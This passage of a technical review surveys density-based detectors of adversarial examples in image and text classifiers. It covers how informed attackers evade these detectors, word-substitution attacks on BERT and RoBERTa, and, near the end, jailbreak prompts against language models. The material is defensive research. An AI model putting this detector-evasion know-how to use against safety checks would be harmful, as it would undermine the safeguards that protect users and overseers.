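| The same, with a Gaussian mixture in the last hidden layer | 87.56% |
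| Several layers, averaged source classes and confusion weights | 92.35% |
| The same, with pairs of features | 92.65% |

Adding the second class improved the AUC by only 0.16 points. Most of the overall gain came from the extra layers and the confusion weights. Even the 0.16 is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives 81.59% for what appears to be the same two-class detector, which would make it slightly worse than the single density. Miller and colleagues wrote that going from one class to two often brings a much larger gain than going from two to all ten. The MNIST results with noise support this claim, but the results here do not.

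Clean images that the network mislabels account for some of the errors. When Miller and colleagues removed them from the test, the AUC of the version with three layers and a mixture rose from 87.56% to 91.55%. In another test, the final detector had an overall false positive rate of 8.45% but flagged 15.92% of the mislabelled images. The formula predicts this, because a mislabelled image may well have a higher density under its true class.

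Against the Euclidean version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the final detector reached an AUC of 91.07%. It caught 81% of attacks at a false positive rate of 12%, and 96% at a rate of 28%. The best result Miller and colleagues found in Carlini and Wagner's re-test was a detector trained on attacks, which caught 81% at a false positive rate of 28%, though the networks differed. Miller and colleagues did not test the single density against this attack, but they cited the finding that the attack had raised the density of 80% of images.

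Their detector was much weaker against very small changes. At the attack's weakest setting, the AUC fell to 71.12%, but only 31% of attempts fooled the network. All the reported false positive rates are far above the 1% that Carlini and Wagner recommended.

The last hidden layer gave the highest score in only 23% of detections on CIFAR-10, averaged over three attacks, and two earlier layers gave it in the rest. This suggests that much of the evidence that an image has been altered is easier to find in layers before the one the original detector uses.

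### An attacker who knows the detector

Miller and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector on CIFAR-10, with the detector's false positive rate at 14%. At most about 25% of attempts both fooled the network and escaped detection. An attacker who didn't know about the detector and used the Carlini-Wagner attack escaped it 19% of the time at a similar false positive rate, so knowing about the detector seemed to help only a little.

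The 25% is a share of all attempts, including those that failed to change the label. With slightly smaller changes, more than 40% of the images that fooled the network went undetected. The attack was also a simple trial-and-error search that did not use gradients. A stronger search might well succeed more often, so the 25% is best read as a minimum for what an informed attacker can do.

In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a review of attacks and defences, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) conceded that the detector does not defeat an informed attacker, but questioned whether such an attacker is realistic. An attacker can learn about a classifier by sending it inputs and reading the labels, but may have no such way to learn about a detector. They argued that full knowledge of the detector would have to come from an insider, and that a defender could pick one of several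 detectors at random for each input.

This argument is reasonable for a closed system, but it depends on the detector giving no visible response. According to the review, an attacker could test inputs against the detector if the classifier answered "don't know" whenever the detector raised an alarm. Keeping the stored examples secret did not help the defender in Carlini and Wagner's experiment on MNIST.

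When the review extended the tests to CIFAR-100, Miller and colleagues left out the confusion weights because the network made too few mistakes, spread over 100 classes, to estimate each rate reliably. The AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was still above 90%. The detector in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) matched or beat competing methods on CIFAR-10 under simple attacks but did worse than an older method on CIFAR-100 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, probably because its estimates of how the features vary together also become unreliable with many classes.

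The same score can help to detect someone trying to copy a classifier. The attacker sends the classifier many inputs and uses the labels it returns to train an imitation. The most informative inputs lie near the boundary between classes, where the score tends to be high. In a second paper, *When Not to Classify*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018) combined the scores of inputs in batches. When they averaged the scores in each batch, the AUC on MNIST reached about 95% and then stopped improving with larger batches. It worked better to split the batch into groups of five and raise an alarm if any group looked suspicious.

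### Putting the classes on a common scale

The problem of unequal spread arises because the same density can be normal for one class and very low for another. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, avoided it by comparing p-values. A p-value here is the share of clean inputs of a class that are at least as unusual for that class as the input under test. The score is

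log( highest p-value under any other class / p-value under the predicted class ).

In the earlier example, a distance of 1.5 might give a p-value of 0.5 under the widely spread class, and a distance of 1.0 might give 0.001 under the compact one. The score would be −6.2, so the clean input would pass. Comparing densities gave the same input a very high score.

To measure how unusual an input is, Raghuram and colleagues counted how many of its nearest neighbours belong to each class, rather than using densities. They compared the counts with those for clean inputs and combined the results over the layers. They considered density models poorly suited to layers with very many features.

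For the predicted class, Miller, Wang and Kesidis compared each input with all clean inputs that the network gives that label, including its mistakes, so an ordinary mistake is not especially unusual for its predicted class. They expected a low score for a correctly labelled clean input, a medium score for a mislabelled clean input, and a high score for an attack. For inputs that belong to none of the classes, they used only the p-value under the predicted class, because such inputs have no source class to resemble.

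Their detector beat five others in almost all tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, including the one based on local intrinsic dimensionality. They also tested an attack that directly raises the kernel sum of the target class relative to that of the source class. The detector still did best in most of these tests, but the attacker had only partial knowledge of it. They did not compare it with Miller and colleagues' detector, so their results do not show which is better.

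One of the five rival methods was the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) designed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* to find a classifier's mistakes in general. It measures how well the classifier agrees with a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. When the bandwidth is small, Miller and colleagues' kernel score resembles the trust score, because the nearest example dominates each density. P is then nearly always close to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the score depends mainly on whether the nearest example has the label that the network chose.

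Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, compared classes without estimating densities. They added random noise to an input and measured how much the logit of each other class rose relative to that of the predicted class. For an attacked input, noise tends to shift the logits back towards the source class. Because some pairs of classes are naturally easier to confuse, Roth et al. standardised the result and set a separate threshold for each pair. They guessed that the source class was the one that exceeded its threshold by the most.

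Roth and colleagues reported a detection rate of 99% on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate below 1%. They also reported 92% accuracy on attacked images when they replaced the label with the guessed source class. However, the test failed against a custom attack in later work described in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), which attributes the failure to the mistaken belief that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

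*Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) replaces the source class with images that an attack has moved into the predicted class. It compares how likely an input's features are among these images and among clean members of the predicted class. This removes the need to guess the input's original class, but estimating the likelihood for attacked images requires examples of attacks. Without them, the method thresholds the clean likelihood alone, on the same principle as the original density detector.

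### The later version with generative networks

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the density estimates with a pair of neural networks that learn from clean images. The generator produces artificial images of a requested class. The discriminator learns to tell real images from artificial ones and to identify their class. Their best detector uses only the discriminator and computes

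log(probability that the image is real) + log(probability of the predicted class).

A low total raises an alarm. The second term compares classes, because the discriminator's class probabilities add up to one. The first term does not depend on the class, so it can be low even when the predicted class fits better than any other. The Kullback-Leibler score misses this case.

Wang and colleagues compared this detector with the single kernel density and with ADA. They also tested high-confidence attacks, which the earlier work had not done. They measured the area under the part of the ROC curve with false positive rates below 20%. The table shows that area divided by 0.2, which is the average detection rate over this range. Guessing would give 10%.

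| Dataset and attack | Single density | ADA | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 94.4% | 86.6% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 94.6% | 85.8% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 94.0% | 91.2% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 29.2% | 80.1% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 26.7% | 79.7% | 94.1% |
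| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 82.1% | 89.1% | 91.0% |

On MNIST, the single density beat ADA against all three attacks. On CIFAR-10, ADA was far better against the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the single density caught fewer than a third of those attacks on average. The pattern was similar on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of larger photographs with 200 classes. The averages there against the low-confidence attack were 28% for the single density, 67% for ADA and 79% for the discriminator.

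ADA detected low-confidence and high-confidence attacks almost equally well, although its formula implies that confident attacks should be harder to detect. One likely reason is that ADA uses several layers, and this implication is strongest for the last one. The test was also fairly mild, because high confidence meant a probability of at least 90% for the target class. At exactly 90%, the score is still 0.105 when P is (1, 0), which is higher than for many clean images. A much more confident attack might have evaded detection more often.

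Wang and colleagues' plots of CIFAR-10 features show why the choice of layer matters. The plots include cat images that an attack had altered so that the network classified them as dogs. In the first convolutional layer, the altered images were still among the clean cats. By the eleventh, they were between the cats and the dogs, and in the last hidden layer some were very close to clean dogs. Wang and colleagues concluded that even a powerful density model could not reliably separate clean and attacked images using the last layer alone. The plots reduce each layer to two dimensions, so they may hide differences in the other dimensions, but they are consistent with the weak results for the single density.

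The discriminator's results also roughly indicate how often a detector can identify the source class. In 83% to 84% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images it detected, the class it rated most likely, other than the predicted one, was the source class. If ADA's density estimates are no better at this, its basic version would compare the predicted class with the wrong alternative at least one time in six.

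Learning the images directly also has problems. One detector uses the generator to try to recreate the input and measures the error. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as guessing, because the generator could not recreate clean photographs accurately either. Training the two networks took about an hour and a half for CIFAR-10 and 15 hours for Tiny-ImageNet.

An informed attacker could still fool both the discriminator and the classifier. This required larger changes and more computation than fooling the classifier alone, but Wang and colleagues succeeded with every image they tried when they set no limit on the size of the change.

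## Training the network to suit the detector: Pang and colleagues, 2018

The methods so far aim for a better detection score without changing the network. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (NeurIPS 2018), Pang, Du and colleagues kept Feinman and colleagues' density detector but changed how the network was trained. They wanted clean inputs to occupy a smaller part of the feature space, leaving fewer places where an attacked input could look normal.

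Ordinary training has no such goal. It minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. As *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, this loss depends only on the differences between logits. Inputs with about the same loss can lie anywhere between two parallel planes in feature space, so the loss does not directly control their density.

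### Reverse cross-entropy

Reverse cross-entropy uses a different target. With L classes, the target is zero for the true class and 1/(L−1) for each of the others. If the true class comes first, the target is (0, 1/2, 1/2) for three classes and (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for four. The loss is

reverse cross-entropy = −(1/(L−1)) · Σ log( probability of class i ),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Training with this loss produces a network that gives the true class the lowest probability. Pang and colleagues then flip the sign of every logit, which makes the lowest score the highest, and use the network in the normal way.

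The table works through two possible outputs for three classes, with the true class first.

| Logits in training | Probabilities in training | Reverse cross-entropy | Probabilities after the flip | Ordinary cross-entropy after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 1, 1) | (0.003, 0.498, 0.498) | 0.697 | (0.987, 0.007, 0.007) | 0.013 |
| (−4, 2, 0) | (0.002, 0.879, 0.119) | 1.129 | (0.980, 0.002, 0.018) | 0.021 |

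After the sign flip, both three-class outputs give the true class a probability of about 98%, so ordinary cross-entropy barely distinguishes them. Reverse cross-entropy is much higher for the second output because its two wrong classes have unequal scores. The first output almost reaches the three-class minimum of log 2, or 0.693. In a separate example with four classes, training logits of (−4, 1, 1, 1) become probabilities of (0.980, 0.007, 0.007, 0.007) after the flip.

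A simpler way to even out the wrong classes' probabilities is label smoothing, which adds the same term to ordinary cross-entropy with a weight λ. But the output that minimizes this loss gives the true class a probability of only 1/(1+λ), or 91% for λ = 0.1, while reverse training has no such limit. Pang and colleagues proved that if every probability in training is within a small error α of its target, the true class's final probability is within α(L−1)² of 1, and the wrong classes' final probabilities differ by at most 2α²(L−1)². For ten classes and α = 0.001, these bounds are 0.081 and 0.00016. For a thousand classes, the first bound restricts the probability only if α is below about one in a million.

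### Why equal scores might leave less room

Logits are weighted sums of the features, so making two of them equal confines the feature vector to a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the full space. Making the logits of all L−1 wrong classes equal imposes L−2 such conditions.

With three classes and two features there is one condition, which leaves a line. Suppose each logit is the feature vector's component along one of three directions, 120 degrees apart. The clean inputs of each class then lie on a ray from the origin in that class's direction. Take a clean input of the first class at a distance of 4 from the origin. An attacker who wants the second label has several places to aim for:

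| Where the attack ends | Distance moved | Probability of the second class |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest point on the boundary | 3.46 | 49% |
| Nearest point on the second class's ray (the origin) | 4.00 | 33% |
| A second-class input 4 from the origin | 6.93 | 99.5% |

Without a detector, the attacker can stop just past the boundary. If a detector accepts only inputs near the rays, the attacker has to move the features further or accept a very low confidence. Pang and colleagues proved more generally that if a clean input has equal scores for the wrong classes, and the attacker keeps them equal all the way to the boundary, the confidence there is 1/L.

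This idea is related to the previous section's comparison between classes. An input just past the boundary still has a high score for its source class, so the scores of the classes other than the predicted one are uneven. To measure this, Pang and colleagues rescaled those classes' probabilities to add up to one and took their entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. In the example, the entropy is 0.69 for the clean input and 0.19 at the nearest point on the boundary.

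However, equal scores alone do not make the clean features low-dimensional in a real network. The usual ResNet-32 for small images has 64 features in its last hidden layer. With ten classes, equal scores impose eight conditions on these features, which leaves a 56-dimensional set. The density detector gains much only if clean features are also compact in those remaining directions, which the theorems do not guarantee. Pang and colleagues support the claim with a two-dimensional plot of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but they made it with t-SNE, which does not preserve distances.

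### Results against uninformed attackers

Reverse training had almost no effect on accuracy on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the error rate went from 7.13% to 7.02% with ResNet-32 and from 6.49% to 6.60% with the deeper ResNet-56. The table gives the density detector's AUC on ResNet-32 after each kind of training. The target class in the targeted iterative attack is the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and the high-confidence attack uses κ = 10.

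| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, reverse | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Iterative | 90.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Iterative, targeted | 96.2% | 98.6% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| Saliency map | 97.7% | 99.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 91.1% | 99.6% | 75.4% | 91.8% |

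Reverse training raised the AUC most against the high-confidence attack on CIFAR-10, from 75.4% to 91.8%. This attack pushes features deep into the wrong class, so the original detector was weakest against it. Reverse training made little difference where density already worked well, and it slightly lowered the AUC for the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10.

Equal scores on the wrong classes do not fully explain the gain. When Pang and colleagues used the entropy of the wrong classes as the detector, its AUC against the high-confidence attack on CIFAR-10 was only 53.6%, even after reverse training. The density detector must therefore have picked up some other change in the features. They also used a narrower kernel for the reverse-trained network and did not report how much of the difference came from the kernel.

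Reverse training also helped with noisy images. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, random noise changed the densities so much that the detector could not distinguish noisy images from images altered by the saliency map or high-confidence attacks. On the reverse-trained network, noisy images had densities similar to those of clean ones. This matters in practice because cameras produce noise even when there is no attacker.

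One conference reviewer of *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* still considered the AUCs poor and expected many false alarms. The reviewer also pointed out that an attacker might want to cause alarms. If a car hands control back to its driver whenever the detector flags an input, an attacker can disable the automatic driving without producing a wrong label.

### The informed attacker

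Pang and colleagues then used the attack Carlini and Wagner designed against the density detector. The attack penalises an altered image until its density exceeds the median for the training images. The table gives the share of altered images that stayed below the median, and so failed to evade the detector. The size of the change is measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column converts this to the Euclidean distance used earlier, with pixels between 0 and 1.

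| Dataset and training | Below the median | Size of change | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1% | 17.12 | 1.88 |
| MNIST, reverse | 77% | 31.59 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, reverse | 12% | 3.89 | 0.85 |

On MNIST this is a substantial improvement, but on CIFAR-10, 88% of the altered images still had a higher density than the median training image. A threshold set at that median would reject half the training images and still miss 88% of these attacks. A lower, more realistic threshold might miss more.

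Pang and colleagues instead relied on the size of the changes. They described the noise as "macroscopic" and argued that the altered images were not strictly adversarial examples, because a person could see the difference. One reviewer agreed that the difference was visible in the published examples. A later survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), repeated the claim.

The claim is plausible for MNIST, where the changes average 12% of the full brightness range, but doubtful for CIFAR-10, where they average 1.5%. Researchers commonly let attacks on CIFAR-10 change every colour value by up to 8 out of 255, and *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls such changes imperceptible. An attack that changed every value by the full 8 would have a root-mean-square change of 8, about twice the 3.89 reported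 here. Noise concentrated in a few pixels is easier to see than noise spread evenly, so some of the images may well have looked wrong, but the average does not suggest that most did.

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner had needed an average distance of 3.81 on an ordinary network. That is more than the 3.47 Pang and colleagues needed on their reverse-trained network and twice the 1.88 they needed on their ordinary one. The choice of network, or how well the attack worked on it, made about as much difference to the distance as reverse training did.

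These attacks used κ = 0, so the network only just preferred the wrong label and a threshold on confidence could have caught many of them. When Pang and colleagues raised κ to 5, none of the altered images got past the median density. This is not strong evidence for combining the two thresholds, because the attack failed just as completely on the ordinary network. The attack also had no fixed limit on the size of the change, and an ordinary photograph of the target class will often have both high confidence and above-median density, so successful inputs must exist and the search was too weak to find them.

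The informed attack was also slow, taking an average of about 700 seconds per image on the ordinary networks and 1,300 seconds on the reverse-trained ones. This is an obstacle only to an attacker who needs many images.

Altered images made on one network did not transfer well to another. When Pang and colleagues ran the informed attack on ResNet-32 and tested the resulting CIFAR-10 images on ResNet-56, fewer than 15% fooled the second network. The density detector's AUC was 75.0% when both networks had ordinary training and 84.9% when both had reverse training. It was around 90% when the two networks were trained differently, so an attacker benefits from knowing which loss the defender used.

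### The Gaussian mixture loss

Reverse cross-entropy shapes the features indirectly, through the scores of the wrong classes. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, specified where the features should lie. Their network learns a mean μₖ for each class, and the probability of class k is proportional to

exp( −½ · ‖f(x) − μₖ‖² ).

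The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of these probabilities plus a penalty proportional to the average squared distance from the feature vector to all the class means. Without the penalty, an input could lie far from every mean and still have a low loss, as long as its own class's mean was clearly the nearest.

The penalty pulls every feature vector towards the common centre of all the class means, not towards the mean of its own class. This is because the average squared distance to all the means equals the squared distance to their centre, plus a term that does not depend on the input. The penalty therefore limits how far the features can spread, but does not by itself make each class compact. An earlier version of the loss, in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* (2018), did pull each feature vector towards its own class's mean.

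The newer version makes classes compact mainly through a margin, which requires each training input to be closer to its own class's mean than to any other class's mean by a set factor. In squared distance, the factor was 2 for MNIST, 1.3 for CIFAR-10 and only 1.01 for ImageNet, because Wan and colleagues expected larger margins to make training harder when there are many classes.

Wan and colleagues used the same density detector, also with ResNet-32. On CIFAR-10, its AUC after training with the Gaussian mixture loss was 99.3% against the fast gradient sign method and 99.2% against the Carlini-Wagner attack. With ordinary training, they measured 71.2% and 76.5%. Pang and colleagues had reported 99.7% and 95.3% for the same type of network with ordinary training, so most of the apparent gain depends on which baseline is used. Wan and colleagues also took nearly all their figures for reverse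 cross-entropy from Pang and colleagues' paper, so their comparison of the two losses mixes results from different experiments.

The Gaussian mixture loss has a clearer advantage on large datasets. On ImageNet, it raised the AUC from 85.6% to 99.5% against the Carlini-Wagner attack and from 72.6% to 92.6% against the iterative attack. It also lowered ResNet-50's error rate on clean images from 24.7% to 23.3%. Reverse cross-entropy had trouble converging on ImageNet. Wan and colleagues thought that requiring equal scores for 999 wrong classes was too strong a constraint.

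Their results for the informed attacker are below. "Attacks that passed" is the share of attacks that produced the target label and had a density above the median training density.

| Dataset and training | AUC | Size of change | Attacks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 55.6% | 18.42 | 98.8% |
| MNIST, reverse | 67.9% | 31.59 | 86.9% |
| MNIST, Gaussian mixture | 84.9% | 42.29 | 68.1% |
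| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 53.8% | 1.26 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, reverse | 64.6% | 3.89 | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian mixture | 84.3% | 7.82 | 70.1% |

The Gaussian mixture loss did better than reverse cross-entropy on every measure, and the attacker needed changes twice as large on CIFAR-10. But about 70% of attacks still passed a threshold that would reject half the training images.

The MNIST results in the table are hard to explain. Attacks passed the reverse-trained network 86.9% of the time, but the 2018 paper implies only 23%, with exactly the same average change of 31.59. If the higher figure is right, reverse training protects little better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

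The AUCs also look too high to be consistent with the pass rates. An attacked image that exceeds the median density should look less suspicious than about half of the clean images. If 70.1% of attacks exceed the median, the AUC can be at most about 65%. An AUC of 84.3% would require at least 78% of clean test images to be denser than the median training image. The expected share is below half, because networks fit their training images better than new ones. The pass rates are safer to rely on, since they come directly from the attack's own criterion.

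### Later tests of shaped features

There is little later evidence on either loss. Wan and colleagues' table appears to have the only later figures for reverse cross-entropy under the informed attack. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* re-tested the 2018 version of the Gaussian mixture loss without a detector, measuring only how many attacked CIFAR-10 images the network labelled correctly. Against a targeted attack with ten steps, accuracy was 37.6%, compared with at most 1% after ordinary training. With 50 steps, it fell to 8.9%. Against an untargeted attack with 50 steps, it was 4.9%, compared with 3.6% after ordinary training. Shaping the features had mostly increased the number of steps the attack needed, so tests with short attacks can overstate robustness. A density detector might still have caught some of these images.

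Compact classes do not necessarily stop attackers. If ordinary training continues long after the network labels every training image correctly, the features of each class cluster more and more tightly around the class mean, and the means spread out at equal angles. Researchers call this neural collapse. The network then also gives all the wrong classes nearly equal scores on its training images, which is what reverse cross-entropy aims for.

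Su and colleagues attacked collapsed networks on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. The attacked features jumped from their own class to within a small angle of another class's mean. Targeted attacks succeeded every time and moved the features close to the direction of the target class. The attacked features varied more in length than clean ones, so a density detector might still have flagged some of them, though Su and colleagues did not test one. The collapse was also much weaker on test images. A detector's threshold has to accept these more scattered clean features, which leaves more room for attacks than if they clustered as tightly as the training features.

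Adversarial training instead trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Su and colleagues found that after this training, clean and attacked training images gathered around the same class means. This helps classification but removes much of the difference in density that the detector needs.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, tested the density detector on such a network. The network labelled more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so they measured how well the detector separated wrong labels from right ones, rather than attacked images from clean ones. With changes of up to 8/255, density reached an AUC of 58.8%, while the network's confidence reached 76.8%. The attacker was not trying to evade either measure.

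Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason to doubt that a detector can avoid the difficulty of robust classification. Suppose a detector accepts a clean image and rejects every wrongly labelled image within a distance ε of it. If an attacker moves the image by up to ε/2 and the detector rejects the result, one can search within another ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts. Such an image always exists, because the original is within range. Any accepted image found this way is within ε of the original, so its label must be correct. The search is far too slow to use, but it turns any robust detector into a classifier robust at half the distance.

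Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, including Feinman and colleagues'. For 12 of them, the reported detection rates implied a classifier more robust than any researchers had built, mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against uninformed attackers. Reverse cross-entropy and the Gaussian mixture loss were not among the 14, but the argument also applies to them. Features that made density reliable against every informed attacker would also solve much of the harder problem of labelling attacked images correctly.

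## Class densities in text classifiers and language models

A text classifier also has feature vectors and predicted classes, so class densities can be used to check its inputs in the same way. The attacks are different because words can't change by a tiny amount as pixels can. A word-substitution attack swaps words for near-synonyms, which are meant to keep the meaning the same for a human reader, until the classifier's label changes.

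*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Kim, Jang and Kwak, 2022) adapted the density detector to word-level attacks on text classifiers. Its method, robust density estimation, replaces the sum of kernels with one Gaussian distribution per class and needs no examples of attacks.

### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues tested their detector mainly on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that are trained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned for a task such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The models' feature vectors have 768 entries.

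1. Run 8,000 training texts through the classifier and store their feature vectors.
2. Reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 100 with kernel PCA.
3. For each class, estimate the mean and covariance of the reduced vectors in a way that resists outliers.
4. For a new text, compute the reduced vector and its density under the predicted class's Gaussian. Raise an alarm if the density is low.

The covariance matrix describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together. In 768 dimensions it has 295,296 distinct entries, compared with 5,050 in 100 dimensions. Yoo and colleagues found that some directions in the full space had a variance of about 10⁻¹². The Gaussian divides the squared distance along each direction by the variance in that direction, so an error of 0.001 in one of these directions can add a million to the total.

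Ordinary PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Kernel PCA does the same after a non-linear transformation. With a Gaussian kernel, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the kernel values between the input and the stored texts, plus a constant. The method therefore uses kernels to build coordinates rather than to measure density. Inputs very far from all the stored texts map to almost the same point, because all their kernel values are close to zero. The detector flags them only if that point has a low density.

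Yoo and colleagues estimated the covariance with the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the subset of examples that fills the smallest volume. With their settings, the subset contains just over half of each class. Suppose a class has features at 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and a stray 9.0. The Gaussian fitted to all four has a mean of 4.9 and a variance of 5.8, so for an attacked input at 2.2, the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance is only 1.2. Without the stray example, the mean is 3.5, the variance is 0.17 and the scaled squared distance is 10.1.

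### One Gaussian or a sum of kernels

The squared distance in a Gaussian is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. For a reduced vector z and a class with mean μ and covariance Σ, it is

M² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

If a class has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, moving 2 away from the mean gives M² = 1 in the wide direction and 16 in the narrow one. A Gaussian fitted to a moderate number of examples can capture this difference. The detector's kernel is equally wide in all directions, so a sum of kernels shows the shape of a class only if there are enough examples to fill it, and filling it is hard in hundreds of dimensions.

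A single Gaussian cannot represent gaps or distinct clusters. Like a very wide kernel, it can give the highest density to an empty region in the middle of a class.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced a Mahalanobis detector for image classifiers. The detector uses a separate mean for each class but one covariance matrix for all classes. This makes the covariance easier to estimate, but it ignores differences in spread between classes. The score is the distance to the closest class, which need not be the predicted one. An attacked input that lies among its source class's data can therefore pass, even though its density under the predicted class is low.

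Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussians by a link to the softmax function. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the quadratic terms cancel between classes, and the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. However, a good softmax classifier can have features that are far from Gaussian, because multiplying every class's density by the same function of the features leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

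Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector reached an AUC of 95.84% with a 34-layer residual network, compared with 55.93% for a detector combining kernel density with the network's highest class probability. They trained both detectors on examples of attacks. The shape of the density explains at most part of the difference, because the Mahalanobis detector also combined scores from several layers and adjusted each input slightly before scoring it. In a separate test with images from a different dataset, these two additions raised its AUC from 93.92% to 99.14%.

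### Results on text

Yoo and colleagues used four attacks. TextFooler and PWWS take synonyms from word lists, BAE uses a language model to find words that fit the context, and adjusted TextFooler allows only very close substitutes. All four stop once the predicted label changes. The table gives the results for BERT, with the AUC before the slash and the share of attacks detected at a 10% false positive rate after it.

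| Dataset | Median length | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Adjusted TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 161 | 97.7% / 96.6% | 95.2% / 87.8% | 96.9% / 93.8% | 98.7% / 98.8% |
| Yelp, restaurant reviews | 152 | 96.4% / 97.9% | 94.9% / 92.7% | 96.2% / 97.1% | 96.4% / 99.8% |
| AG-News, news items | 44 | 96.9% / 95.8% | 95.4% / 88.7% | 96.9% / 96.6% | 97.5% / 98.2% |
| SST-2, film review sentences | 16 | 87.7% / 66.1% | 86.6% / 54.3% | 81.0% / 48.0% | not tested |

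Yoo and colleagues' robust density estimation had a higher AUC than the rival detectors in 29 of 30 settings across both networks. The exception was the PWWS attack on SST-2 with BERT, where the AUC of a detector based on rare words was 0.1 points higher. But at the chosen threshold, that detector caught 79.9% of attacks, compared with 54.3% for robust density estimation.

Performance was worst on SST-2, whose texts are about a tenth as long as IMDB reviews. Yoo and colleagues suggested that short sentences are the cause. BERT was about equally accurate on SST-2 (92.4%) and IMDB (91.9%), so misclassified clean texts cannot explain the difference.

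Most of the improvement over a plain Gaussian on IMDB came from kernel PCA. It raised the detection rate for TextFooler attacks on BERT from 86.3% to 96.3%, and the robust covariance added only 0.3 points. The robust covariance mattered more on SST-2, where it raised the detection rate for PWWS attacks on RoBERTa from 53.1% to 67.7%. On Yelp, the plain Gaussian's AUC was only about 67% with BERT but about 95% with RoBERTa. Directions with almost no variance could be responsible for this gap, although Yoo and colleagues found them in both networks.

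Yoo and colleagues described the plain Gaussian as Lee and colleagues' method, but they gave each class its own covariance, scored inputs under the predicted class and used only one layer. They did not test a sum of kernels, so their results don't show which kind of density works better on text.

The tests used about equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. In another test on IMDB, attacked texts were only about a tenth of the total, because adjusted TextFooler rarely succeeds. The AUC hardly changed, but the reported scores imply that about four in ten flagged texts were clean.

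The detector's AUC on IMDB fell from 95.2–98.6% to 92.0–94.7% against an attacker who knew about the detector but did not have full access to the model. Yoo and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with full access could evade the detector.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested robust density estimation on the same benchmark with BERT. The method reached AUCs between 94.4% and 98.0%, close to the original results, but the paper's own detector did better in 11 of 12 settings. That detector uses a separate network trained to spot replaced words. It hides the five most suspicious words and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. The paper did not include SST-2, so it is unclear whether its detector works better on short sentences.

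### Why a prompt has no predicted class

Large language models answer open-ended prompts, and the main concern for them is a different attack, the jailbreak. This is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. It need not be a slightly altered copy of a harmless prompt.

The density detector needs a predicted class and stored examples of that class. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and one prompt can have many good answers. Treating the first word of the answer as the class would group together prompts on different subjects whose answers happen to start with the same word, and there is no reason to expect their features to form a group that excludes jailbreaks. A jailbreak also has no source class, because it does not turn a correct label into a wrong one.

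Researchers therefore sort reference prompts into groups themselves, usually benign and malicious, and measure how close a new prompt is to each group. Unlike the original detector, this method doesn't check whether an input resembles the class that the network chose for it. A separate classifier that labels prompts as safe or harmful does predict classes, so the original detector could in principle protect it.

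### Distances between hidden states

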